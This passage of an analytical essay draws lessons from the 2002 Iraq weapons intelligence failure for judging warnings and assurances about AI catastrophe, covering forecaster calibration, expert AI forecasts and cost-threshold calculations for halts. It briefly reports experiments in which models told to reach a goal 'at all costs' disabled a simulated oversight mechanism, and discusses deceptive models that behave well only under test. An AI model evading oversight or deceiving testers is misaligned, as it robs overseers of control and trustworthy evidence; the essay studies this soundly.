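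Warnings about Curveball accumulated. In 2000 an American who met him noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service handling him had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it tended to believe much of what he said. Around the time of the estimate, a representative of the first service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be inventing things.

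The agencies attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". Three other people had mentioned mobile factories, but each had supplied a single report. The Defense Department had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 without withdrawing his report, so analysts went on using it. Another took back his story after the invasion. Kerr and colleagues found that, across American clandestine reporting, officers often described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought they had more corroboration than they did.

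In December 2002 a CIA officer from the division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003 without hearing of these doubts. Senior CIA officials later gave conflicting accounts of who had told whom about them. Travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a biological weapons site.

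His stories also influenced the judgement on chemical weapons. Some chemical analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a programme, but they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Their other main evidence was satellite pictures of a type of tanker lorry that Iraq had once used to move chemical weapons. They inferred that the lorries were carrying such weapons again, that so many lorries meant the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have restarted production. The conclusion depended on the lorries carrying weapons, but they could have been carrying water or fighting fires.

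Even if each of four such steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is only about 41% likely. The agencies did not carry the uncertainty of one step into the next. They also misread an apparent increase in lorry traffic in spring 2002. The United States had recently expanded its satellite coverage of the sites, so analysts may only have been looking at more pictures.

### Evidence that cannot count against a claim

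Iraq had fooled the agencies about its nuclear programme before 1991, and analysts were determined not to be fooled again. The WMD Commission said the result was a theory that "almost could not be disproved". When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. When satellite pictures showed a wall blocking the route that Curveball's lorries supposedly took, they suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary structure as a deception. A CIA memorandum treated years of fruitless searches for the mobile factories as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

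A calculation shows the mistake. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that the factories exist, and that a search would have a 30% chance of finding them if they did. After one failed search, they should be about 74% sure, and after five independent failures, about 40% sure. Even if Iraq hides things so well that a search has no chance of success, a failed search should leave the figure at 80%, not raise it. A finding supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. So if finding a factory would support the claim, failing to find one must count against it at least slightly.

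Concealment can be evidence of weapons. Iraq did obstruct inspectors, and a country with banned weapons has more reason to do so. But analysts had already counted this obstruction when they formed their suspicion, and they counted it again each time they used it to explain away a contrary fact.

The obstruction also had another explanation. Saddam Hussein wanted to escape UN sanctions but also to look strong at home and abroad, so he secretly destroyed his weapons and continued to behave as if he had them. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper examining whether he might have disarmed. Kerr and colleagues add that the agencies collected intelligence to fill in details of the supposed programmes and did not try to find out whether the programmes existed.

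Analysts also reversed the burden of proof. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) suggests that they may have assumed Iraq still had anything it had not conclusively shown to be destroyed. American policy required Iraq to prove it had disarmed. The WMD Commission accepts that a government may adopt such a policy, but says analysts estimating what Iraq had should not have treated a failure to prove disarmament as proof of weapons.

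### Lost caveats and interrupted inspections

The estimate contained warnings about its own weakness, but they were easy to miss. After twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the agencies admitted on page 13 that they knew even less about the programme than they had before the 1991 war.

The public had less chance of seeing the doubts. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the classified text with *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the version that the CIA released a week before Congress voted on the war. The CIA had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, along with the table of confidence levels and the State Department's long dissent on the nuclear programme. "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes became "Iraq has continued" them. The CIA also left out the estimated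 size of the chemical stockpile, so not every change made the public version more alarming.

Whether politicians pressed analysts to exaggerate is disputed. The WMD Commission found no evidence that they did, and the analysts it asked all denied changing their judgements under pressure. The Carnegie Endowment finds this hard to believe, given the Vice President's repeated visits to the CIA and the speed with which the agencies wrote the estimate. A later commentary from Carnegie Endowment (2005) cites two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning Curveball's reliability. The analysts' denials do not settle the matter, because people can adapt to what their superiors want without feeling pressured. Some analysts also told the Commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops were about to face whatever weapons Iraq had. That was a sensible way to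 protect soldiers, but the agencies never told readers they were doing it.

Inspections could have corrected some of these errors. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, soon concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. When the agency received the Niger documents from the United States, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The inspectors were already answering the questions on which the nuclear case depended when the invasion cut their work short in March 2003, although more inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons anywhere.

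### Would better analysis have prevented the war?

The WMD Commission doubts that better analysis would have led the agencies to the right answer. Only a handful of officials knew that Saddam had given up his weapons, and his own generals were surprised to hear it in December 2002. Given Iraq's history, it was reasonable to suspect that it still had some. Better analysis would mainly have made the agencies less certain, and they would have warned policymakers that Saddam might be telling the truth.

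A reasonable suspicion of hidden weapons was enough to justify sending inspectors, but it fell far short of the near-certainty that McMahan and Dipert require for a preventive war.

But a more cautious estimate might not have stopped the war, because the estimate probably didn't cause it. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate report, senators requested the estimate in September 2002, when the debate about military action was already under way. The agencies had never before written one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The administration published its doctrine of acting against uncertain threats also in September, before it had the estimate. Kerr and colleagues also found that policymakers ignored the agencies' largely accurate work on what Iraq would be like after Saddam. This suggests that the administration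 used intelligence more to support its policy than to choose it. For members of Congress, however, the estimate was the most authoritative assessment available when they voted. It may have contributed more to their consent than to the administration's decision to fight.

### Questions for warnings and for assurances

The faults in the Iraq estimate suggest questions to ask about any warning of future harm. Assurances of safety need the same scrutiny, because a government that wrongly believes one may fail to act against a real threat.

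| Fault in 2002 | Question for a warning | Question for an assurance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions stacked on assumptions | How likely is each step, given the ones before it? | Could all the safeguards fail for the same reason? |
| Many reports from one source | How many independent experiments or witnesses are there? | Has anyone outside the company repeated the tests? |
| One hypothesis tested alone | What harmless explanation fits the same facts? | What dangerous explanation fits the same facts? |
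| Missing evidence read as concealment | What result would make the harm look less likely? | What result would the company accept as a sign of danger? |
| Burden of proof reversed | Did anyone find danger, or only fail to prove safety? | Did anyone find safety, or only fail to prove danger? |
| More searching mistaken for more activity | Are there more incidents, or more people looking for them? | Are there fewer incidents, or fewer people looking? |
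| Caveats dropped | What doubts did the original researchers express? | Which tests does the public summary leave out? |
| Inspections cut short | Could further testing settle the matter in time? | Did the company stop testing to meet a release date? |

Arguments for AI catastrophe often have several steps. Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control, for example, has three conditions. If each were 50% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be one in eight. The danger could still be greater than that, because a catastrophe might come about some other way, just as Iraq could have had chemical weapons regardless of what the lorries were carrying.

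Assurances of safety can contain the same kind of error. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail together one time in a thousand. But if the same weakness causes every failure, they fail together one time in ten.

In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. The models may have had a general tendency to resist control, or they may have been following an extreme instruction. Showing that a model could undermine oversight does not establish which, just as showing that a tube could go into a centrifuge did not establish what it was for. Researchers can remove the instruction and see whether the behaviour continues. If it does, the harmless explanation becomes much weaker. A newspaper that reports the behaviour without mentioning the instruction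 omits a qualification readers need, as the CIA did when it deleted "we judge".

Evidence is hardest to judge when a model behaves well. Some people who fear AI deception rightly argue that a deceptive model would also behave well in tests, so good behaviour proves little. But good behaviour cannot then count as evidence of deception. If people are 20% sure that a model is deceptive, and a deceptive model would pass a certain test 90% of the time while an honest one would pass 99% of the time, a pass should lower their suspicion to about 18.5% and a failure should raise it to about 71%. The test is therefore useful for warning of deception, even though a pass provides very little reassurance.

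Evidence of deception has to be something an honest model would be less likely to do than a deceptive one, such as behaving well only when there are signs of a test. Someone who treats both good and bad behaviour as evidence of danger is making the same mistake as the analysts who explained away the wall.

Companies and their defenders can make the opposite mistake. If they dismiss every alarming experiment as contrived but cite every reassuring one as proof of safety, no result can count against their view either. A critic who calls an experiment unrealistic should describe a realistic one and say in advance what result would change their mind.

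Reversing the burden of proof is sometimes good policy. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 had no proof of danger, and a legislature could likewise require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. But a developer's failure to show this does not show that the model is dangerous. The failure may justify delaying a release, but it is far too weak as evidence of danger to justify attacking a data centre.

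### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

Researchers can run an AI model thousands of times and alter one condition at a time, whereas Americans could not question Curveball before the war and nobody could repeat events in Iraq under different conditions. Researchers can also train a model to deceive, then check how often a test catches it. This lets them estimate the chance that a search would find deception if it were there, an estimate that analysts of Iraq never had for weapons. The estimate may be too high if deception that arises by accident is harder to detect than deception that researchers planted, or if models behave differently when they pick up signs of a test. Even so, a government that can order more tests has less justification for relying on suspicion.

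AI warnings are harder to check in another respect. The estimate mostly concerned what Iraq already had, and the WMD Commission stressed that the important facts about the tubes were known or knowable in 2002. Warnings of AI catastrophe mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet, so even perfect tests of today's models could not fully verify those warnings, or assurances about future systems.

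The CIA suspected that Curveball had lied to obtain permanent asylum, and one of its officers noted that he became less helpful once he no longer needed help with resettlement. Some of the warnings about AI come from developers who know their systems at first hand, and outsiders can question them and often repeat their experiments. A warning can hurt a developer's interests by inviting regulation, but it can also serve them, because calling a product dangerously powerful advertises it and strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more. Developers who offer reassurance have an even plainer motive, because they want to sell the product.

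Someone who knows how to train a model doesn't necessarily know how armies, markets or governments will respond to it. Curveball's defenders were impressed by the technical detail in his reports, but they needed proof that he had been where he said he was. A government can check an engineer's report that a particular model failed a particular test, but it can't check a general fear, however senior the engineer.

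## Correcting the forecast for the forecaster's record

A government can still find out how often the people who voice a general fear have been right about other things. People regularly asked Sherman Kent, who headed the board responsible for America's national intelligence estimates, for his "batting average". Kent thought "no question could be more legitimate" and none was harder to answer. *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (2016) describes how he and his deputy tried to answer it by reviewing more than 200 estimates from 1955 to 1962.

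Dipert would demand such a record before a preventive war. A record may also show which way a forecaster usually errs, so that a reader can adjust the next forecast. But an adjustment that works for one kind of forecast can badly distort another.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often their predictions come true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the predictions they call 70% likely come true. A single outcome is very weak evidence of calibration, because a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or may just have been unlucky.

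The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over all the forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

Suppose an analyst gives ten statements a 90% chance each, and nine are true. Nine of the squared errors are 0.01 and the tenth is 0.81, so the score, which is their average, is 0.09. If only six are true, the score is 0.33. Saying 60% each time would have scored 0.24. The analyst's 0.33 is also worse than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing can always get by saying 50% to everything.

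A useful forecaster must discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, because in a town where it rains on three days in ten, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day. Readers can correct poor calibration by making the probabilities more or less extreme, but this can't add discrimination that the forecaster lacked.

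### Quick judgements and finished reports

Security officials are badly calibrated when they answer quickly. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials studying at four defence and intelligence colleges. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each gave probabilities for 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Statements they thought 90% likely were true about 57% of the time, and statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

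The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% throughout. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out its benefit to their scores. About 96% of them would have scored better if they had moved every answer towards 50%.

The officials were also too ready to believe whichever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110% on average. People asked about one possibility think of reasons it might be true, and Friedman suggests that this contributed to the CIA's mistake about the aluminium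 tubes.

Brief training improved officials' scores. Friedman had a randomly chosen group spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier officials had been. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for officials who had not done the reading (lower is better), and nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. They still did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

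These were quick answers to a classroom survey, and only 2,546 of them were forecasts. The rest were about facts that the officials could have looked up if the rules had allowed it. The officials were somewhat more overconfident in their forecasts, although those questions may have been harder.

Analysts writing real reports can do much better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports written between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had put 94% of them on the correct side of 50%, and their average Brier score was 0.074. They were underconfident, especially about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. To correct their forecasts, a reader would treat 90% as certain, 75% as 90%, and 10% as zero, whereas the forecasts of Friedman's officials needed the opposite correction.

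The main scores leave out forecasts with unclear outcomes and those worded too vaguely to convert into numbers. When Mandel and Barnes included these forecasts, treating the vague ones as 50%, the average score was still below 0.1.

Both results can be right. The analysts had time, sources and colleagues to argue with, and they could largely choose which forecasts to make, while the officials had to answer whatever Friedman asked. A minister should therefore discount an adviser's first reaction in a meeting much more heavily than a careful report, even one by the same person. Reports still need checking. The Iraq estimate was a finished report, though the agencies wrote it in a hurry.

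### Who wants a bomb, and who is building one

Studies of nuclear intelligence also seem to contradict each other. Miller (2022), in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, scores 199 judgements from American estimates about whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them, usually within ten years. The agencies got about half of their 1957 and 1958 judgements right. In 18 of their 22 errors, they said a country had nuclear ambitions when it didn't. They made this mistake at least twice about each of Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. They stated just 14 judgements as certain, and only 6 of those were true.

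Between 1960 and 1966 the analysts got about 87% right, and 94% of the judgements they stated as certain were true. Miller attributes the improvement to learning and argues against other explanations, including new spy satellites, which were mostly watching other countries, and vaguer wording, which the analysts had not adopted. The improvement was greatest for countries that the agencies had made intelligence targets in 1958. A reader in 1961 who discounted the new estimates because of the errors of 1957 would have dismissed good forecasts, so a correction should rest on a recent record where there is one.

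Miller's early estimates of the number of bombs were too high, but Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority in 2018, reports that when intelligence agencies were wrong, they usually underestimated a country's nuclear progress. He compared how accurately American, British and German intelligence had tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Bollfrass calls the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 a major exception.

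The two studies cover different questions as well as different periods. Miller asks whether agencies could tell which countries would seek a bomb. If a country has no such plan, the agencies can only overestimate it. Bollfrass mostly examines how far a programme has got. A country that is building a bomb hides its work, so agencies tend to underestimate it. After Iraq ended its programme in 1991, the agencies could only overestimate it, but they kept correcting for their earlier underestimate.

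Warnings about AI combine similar questions, such as how quickly the systems are gaining abilities and whether those abilities will lead to disaster. A forecaster may have an excellent record on the first question and none on the second.

### The record of public alarms

People who distrust warnings about AI often point to earlier scares that came to nothing. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, checked 88 health and environmental cases that critics had described as false alarms against later scientific reviews.

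| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No government had acted against the risk | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 |
| Governments had acted against a risk that did not exist | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms concerned a maize disease, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and swine flu. In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and the outbreak fitted several popular theories about how often great epidemics recur. President Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. A member of an earlier expert committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there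 was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this.

About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner reasonably doubt that the decision to vaccinate was clearly wrong given what scientists knew at the time.

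They then conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms, which their figures can't establish. Four of the 88 alleged false alarms held up, but nobody counted the precautionary measures that critics never complained about, so the proportion of all measures that were unnecessary is unknown. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of sources written to argue against regulation. The missed harms in the agency's first volume were also hand-picked, since its editors chose cases in which governments had ignored early warnings.

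Hansen and Tickner also count a case as a false alarm only if scientists are highly confident that the suspected danger was absent, which is hard to show. If all 32 unsettled risks turned out not to exist, and governments had acted against every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to an earlier version of the study because it classed some risks as real on weak grounds, such as a statistical association that nobody had shown to be causal.

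Even allowing for these objections, the critics' lists are unreliable, because they include damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, both of which are real. Anyone who cites such a list against a new warning should first check whether the earlier warnings on it turned out to be right.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

People who forecast AI now have a short record. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. About half were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate on earlier questions about the near future. Participants estimated the probabilities of events over the next few years and of catastrophes up to 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

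By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to what happened on three tests of AI models and in a mathematics competition for the world's best school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
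|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes are limited evidence that forecasters are too cautious about technology. Things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and the outcomes weren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and that raised all four results. The same forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture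 at least thirty times as much as the machines did. Correcting all the forecasts for excessive caution about technology would have made these two worse.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

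Events have also surprised the experts in newer surveys. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. The proof itself doesn't count against a 60% forecast, but if the 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, it comes to only about 4% a year, so the experts probably hadn't expected a proof so soon. The median also conceals wide disagreement among the experts. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half the variation in the forecasts.

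The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave even odds of this by 2028. For the end of 2026, the experts expected the longest task AI could complete at that success rate to be 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. By December 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though possibly less than 80% of the time.

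In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected progress in AI much later than specialists did. By 2026, superforecasters on the institute's panel expected it slightly sooner than the experts did. The participants weren't all the same people, but the change suggests that forecasters can learn from surprises about capabilities. It is much more doubtful that they can learn about catastrophes in the same way.

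### Why a standard correction fails for rare disasters

Friedman advises officials to treat anything they think likely as closer to 60% than to 90%, and anything they think unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. This is good advice for the questions in his survey. But an official who applied it to disasters would have to raise a 1% estimate for an AI catastrophe to more than 25%, and do the same for an asteroid strike next year or any other disaster they were asked about.

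The correction works in the survey because many of its statements were true. When people know less than they think, their forecasts should move towards how often that kind of thing happens, which is their best guide if they know nothing else. That frequency was not very far from 50% in the survey, but it is close to zero for rare disasters.

The correction depends heavily on how common the event is. Suppose that half the statements in the survey were true. Of those that officials called 90% likely, about 57 were true for every 43 that were false, so hearing "90%" should have raised a listener's estimate only from 50% to 57%. Now suppose the same officials say "90%" about a kind of event that happens once in 1,000 opportunities, and that they are no better at recognising it. Their opinion should raise the listener's estimate from 0.1% to about 0.13%. The corrected figures differ by a factor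 of more than 400, although the forecasters and their stated confidence are the same.

The Canadian correction would err in the opposite direction. It changes a forecast of 10% to zero, which did little harm when the forecasts were about Middle Eastern politics over the next few months. If the forecast is about human extinction, the same change would dismiss the risk that needs to be assessed.

There have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, so people have to estimate the probability of one from other cases, and the estimate depends largely on which cases they choose. The probability looks very low if they compare AI to earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and higher if they compare humans to species that met a more capable competitor, which have often done badly. Some critics conclude that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to use.

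Waiting for more results wouldn't help much either, since ordinary scoring hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.0001. Even 100 independent tests would not settle which forecast is right. The probability of seeing no disasters in 100 tests is 37% if the true chance each time is 1%, and 90% if it is 0.1%. A clean record would therefore favour the lower figure by only about two and a half to one, although a government might act very differently on the two figures.

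Anyone who commissions a survey about AI catastrophe can still use one finding from Friedman's survey by asking half the respondents how likely a catastrophe is and the other half how likely it is to be avoided. If the first group says 5% and the second says 99%, the answers add up to 104%, and the form of the question has influenced at least one of them. The four extra points matter for a rare disaster because they are nearly as large as the estimate itself. This check can expose an inconsistency, but it cannot show which answer was better.

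### Short-run accuracy and extinction

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recognised before the tournament that extinction was a poor subject for one (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022). The stakes are extreme, results arrive slowly if at all, and it is hard to find near-term events that would show who is right about the distant future. The organisers still hoped to learn whether the people who were best at short-run questions agreed about the long-run dangers.

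Forecasters' accuracy has so far shown almost no relation to how worried they are about catastrophe. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, every correlation was close to zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about AI. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not substantially change either group's forecasts.

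Superforecasters can argue that specialists overestimate a danger because people who already fear it are more likely to specialize in it. Specialists can reply that superforecasters underestimate it because they made their reputations on questions where predicting no change is usually right. The tournament gives some support to that reply. Always predicting no change did well there, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Someone who believed that catastrophes never happen would score well on such questions until one happened.

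Specialists can also point out that they gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. That is a real advantage, but it supports only part of their case. A superforecaster might think there is a 20% chance that AI far beyond human ability will arrive this century, a 10% chance that humans would then lose control of it, and a 10% chance that losing control would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% chance of extinction by this route. If recent progress persuades the superforecaster to raise the first figure to 80%, the result is 0.8%. A specialist who agrees on the 80% but gives each later step a 50% chance gets 20%.

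In this example, which uses invented numbers, being wrong about the pace of AI changes the answer by a factor of 4, while the disagreement over the later steps changes it by a factor of 25. Scores on mathematics tests are evidence almost entirely about the first step. A government should therefore give more weight to specialists' forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do than to their estimates of extinction risk. It should be equally reluctant to treat superforecasters' general accuracy as proof that extinction is unlikely.

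Forecasters could start building a record on the second step by predicting smaller events, such as how many times in the next year developers will report under California's law that a model has deceived them in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The scores would be imperfect because companies might not notice or report some incidents. But they would concern control over AI systems, which the mathematics tests do not measure.

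## Calculating how likely the harm must be

A government has to work out how likely an AI catastrophe must be to justify each measure against it, and then see whether the forecasts fall above or below that figure. It may not need to decide whether the chance is nearer the superforecaster's 0.8% or the specialist's 20%, because both might be high enough to justify a cheap measure and too low to justify a war.

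### The threshold formula

Four quantities are needed: the probability of the catastrophe if nobody acts (*p*), the loss it would cause (*L*), the cost of acting (*C*), and the share of the danger that acting would remove (*r*). Never acting loses *p* × *L* on average. Acting costs *C* and leaves the rest of the danger in place, so it loses *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Acting has the lower average loss when

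*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a halt to AI development would cost $1 trillion, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and the halt would halve the risk of catastrophe. The halt is then worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe without it is above 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. By this calculation, the specialist should support the halt and the superforecaster should oppose it.

The threshold depends on how much of the danger the precaution removes, which people often overlook when they compare the precaution's cost with the size of the disaster. Leaving it out here would give a threshold of 1%, half the correct figure. If the halt removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold would be 10%.

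Other measures have very different thresholds. A disclosure rule that costs 0.01 and removes 2% of the danger is worth having if the probability exceeds 0.5%, so both forecasters should accept it. A war that costs 30 and removes 60% of the danger is justified only if the probability exceeds 50%, so both should reject it.

### When the action is itself dangerous

A halt could also create danger, for instance by letting a less careful country take the lead. If it adds a 1% chance of an equally bad disaster, the expected loss from the halt doubles from 1 to 2, and the threshold rises from 2% to 4%.

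The risk that the action itself causes harm matters most when the stakes are enormous. Some people argue that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny probability of it justifies drastic action. If the catastrophe means a loss of 10,000 instead of 100 and the halt adds no risk of catastrophe, the threshold falls to 0.02%. But if the halt adds a 1% chance of the same catastrophe, the threshold is 2.02%, and it stays above 2% however large the loss becomes, because the expected harm from the halt grows in the same proportion. Anyone who cites the size of the catastrophe to justify bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres must therefore also estimate the chance that the bombing would lead to a catastrophe of similar size.

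### Waiting for a test

The calculation so far includes only two options for the government, acting now and never acting. Usually the government can also wait, look for more evidence, and act later if that evidence points to harm.

This example leaves out the added danger and assumes a 5% chance that a planned AI system will cause the catastrophe unless someone intervenes. The average loss is 3.5 if the system is halted now (1 for the halt and 2.5 for the remaining danger), compared with 5 if it is never halted.

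Now suppose that a perfect test will soon show whether the system is dangerous. In 95% of cases the test clears it and society loses nothing. In the other 5%, society loses 51 if it can still halt (1 for the halt, plus half of 100) and 100 if it is too late. If *q* is the chance that a halt is still possible after the test, waiting loses

5% × [51*q* + 100 × (1 − *q*)] = 5 − 2.45*q*

Waiting is the best choice only if *q*, the chance that a halt will remain possible, exceeds about 61%. Waiting loses 2.55 if *q* is 100% and about 3.8 if *q* is 50%, in which case halting now is better.

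An imperfect test makes waiting less attractive. If the test misses half the dangerous systems, waiting loses at least 3.775, even if a halt is certain to remain possible, so waiting is never better than halting now. For waiting to be better, the share of dangerous systems that the test catches, multiplied by the chance that a halt is still possible, must exceed 61%. A test that catches 80% of them, with an 80% chance of acting in time, narrowly meets this condition, with a product of 64%.

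The requirement becomes stricter as the danger becomes more likely.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Average loss from halting now | Average loss from never halting | Waiting is best if (share caught × chance of acting in time) exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 3% | 2.5 | 3 | 34% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 5 | 61% |
| 10% | 6 | 10 | 82% |
| 20% | 11 | 20 | 92% |

A test can be valuable even to someone who thinks the danger is too unlikely to justify a halt. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is 1 from never halting, 1.5 from halting now, and 0.51 from waiting for a perfect test that arrives in time. Society should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.49 for the test, nearly half the cost of the halt.

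False alarms from the test matter much less in this example. If the test wrongly flagged one safe system in ten, the required chance of still being able to halt would rise only from 61% to 64%, because an unnecessary halt loses 1 while a timely halt of a dangerous system saves 49. False alarms would matter far more if the action were a war instead of a halt.

### What the sums leave out

Comparing average losses ignores who suffers them. By this method, a war that kills a million foreigners is worthwhile if it saves slightly more than a million lives on average, even if none of the people it kills had done anything wrong. McMahan's objection to killing people who are not liable still applies when a war saves more lives on average than it takes.

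The result also depends on how much of the future counts as part of the loss. If the loss from extinction includes the lives of trillions of possible people, it can be large enough to justify a harmless precaution at almost any probability. The threshold formula has no minimum probability like Dipert's, so anyone who wants one must add and defend it.

The probability may be little more than a guess. Averaging several people's guesses doesn't necessarily help, because the average depends heavily on the most worried person. If 24 advisers say a catastrophe is impossible and one says it is 50% likely, the average is 2%, which is the threshold for the halt.

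### Option value and irreversible steps

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. In the example with a 5% danger, the best choice without a test loses 3.5. If there is a perfect test and a halt remains possible, waiting loses 2.55, so the option of deciding later is worth 0.95. The option is worth nothing if no new information will arrive in time to use.

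The usual advice is to be slow to take irreversible steps. Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to it, since "wait and see" can mean waiting to restrict AI or waiting to build it. One reason to delay the technology is that published model weights cannot be recalled. Another is that it may be hard to stop using AI once schools and businesses depend on it.

But restrictions can be irreversible too, since lifting a halt doesn't bring back lost time or scattered research teams. Even the prospect of stricter laws can discourage inventors. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

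The case for a halt therefore depends partly on how much of its cost a government can save by ending it early. Suppose a perfect test takes half as long as the planned halt, and lifting the halt at that point saves half its cost. A government that halts now and runs the test during the halt loses about 3.03 on average, compared with 3.5 if it has to complete the halt whatever the test shows. Waiting without a halt would then be better only if the chance of still being able to act exceeded 81%, up from 61%. A halt with a fixed end and a testing programme is therefore easier to justify than one without them.

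### How slowly should society adopt AI?

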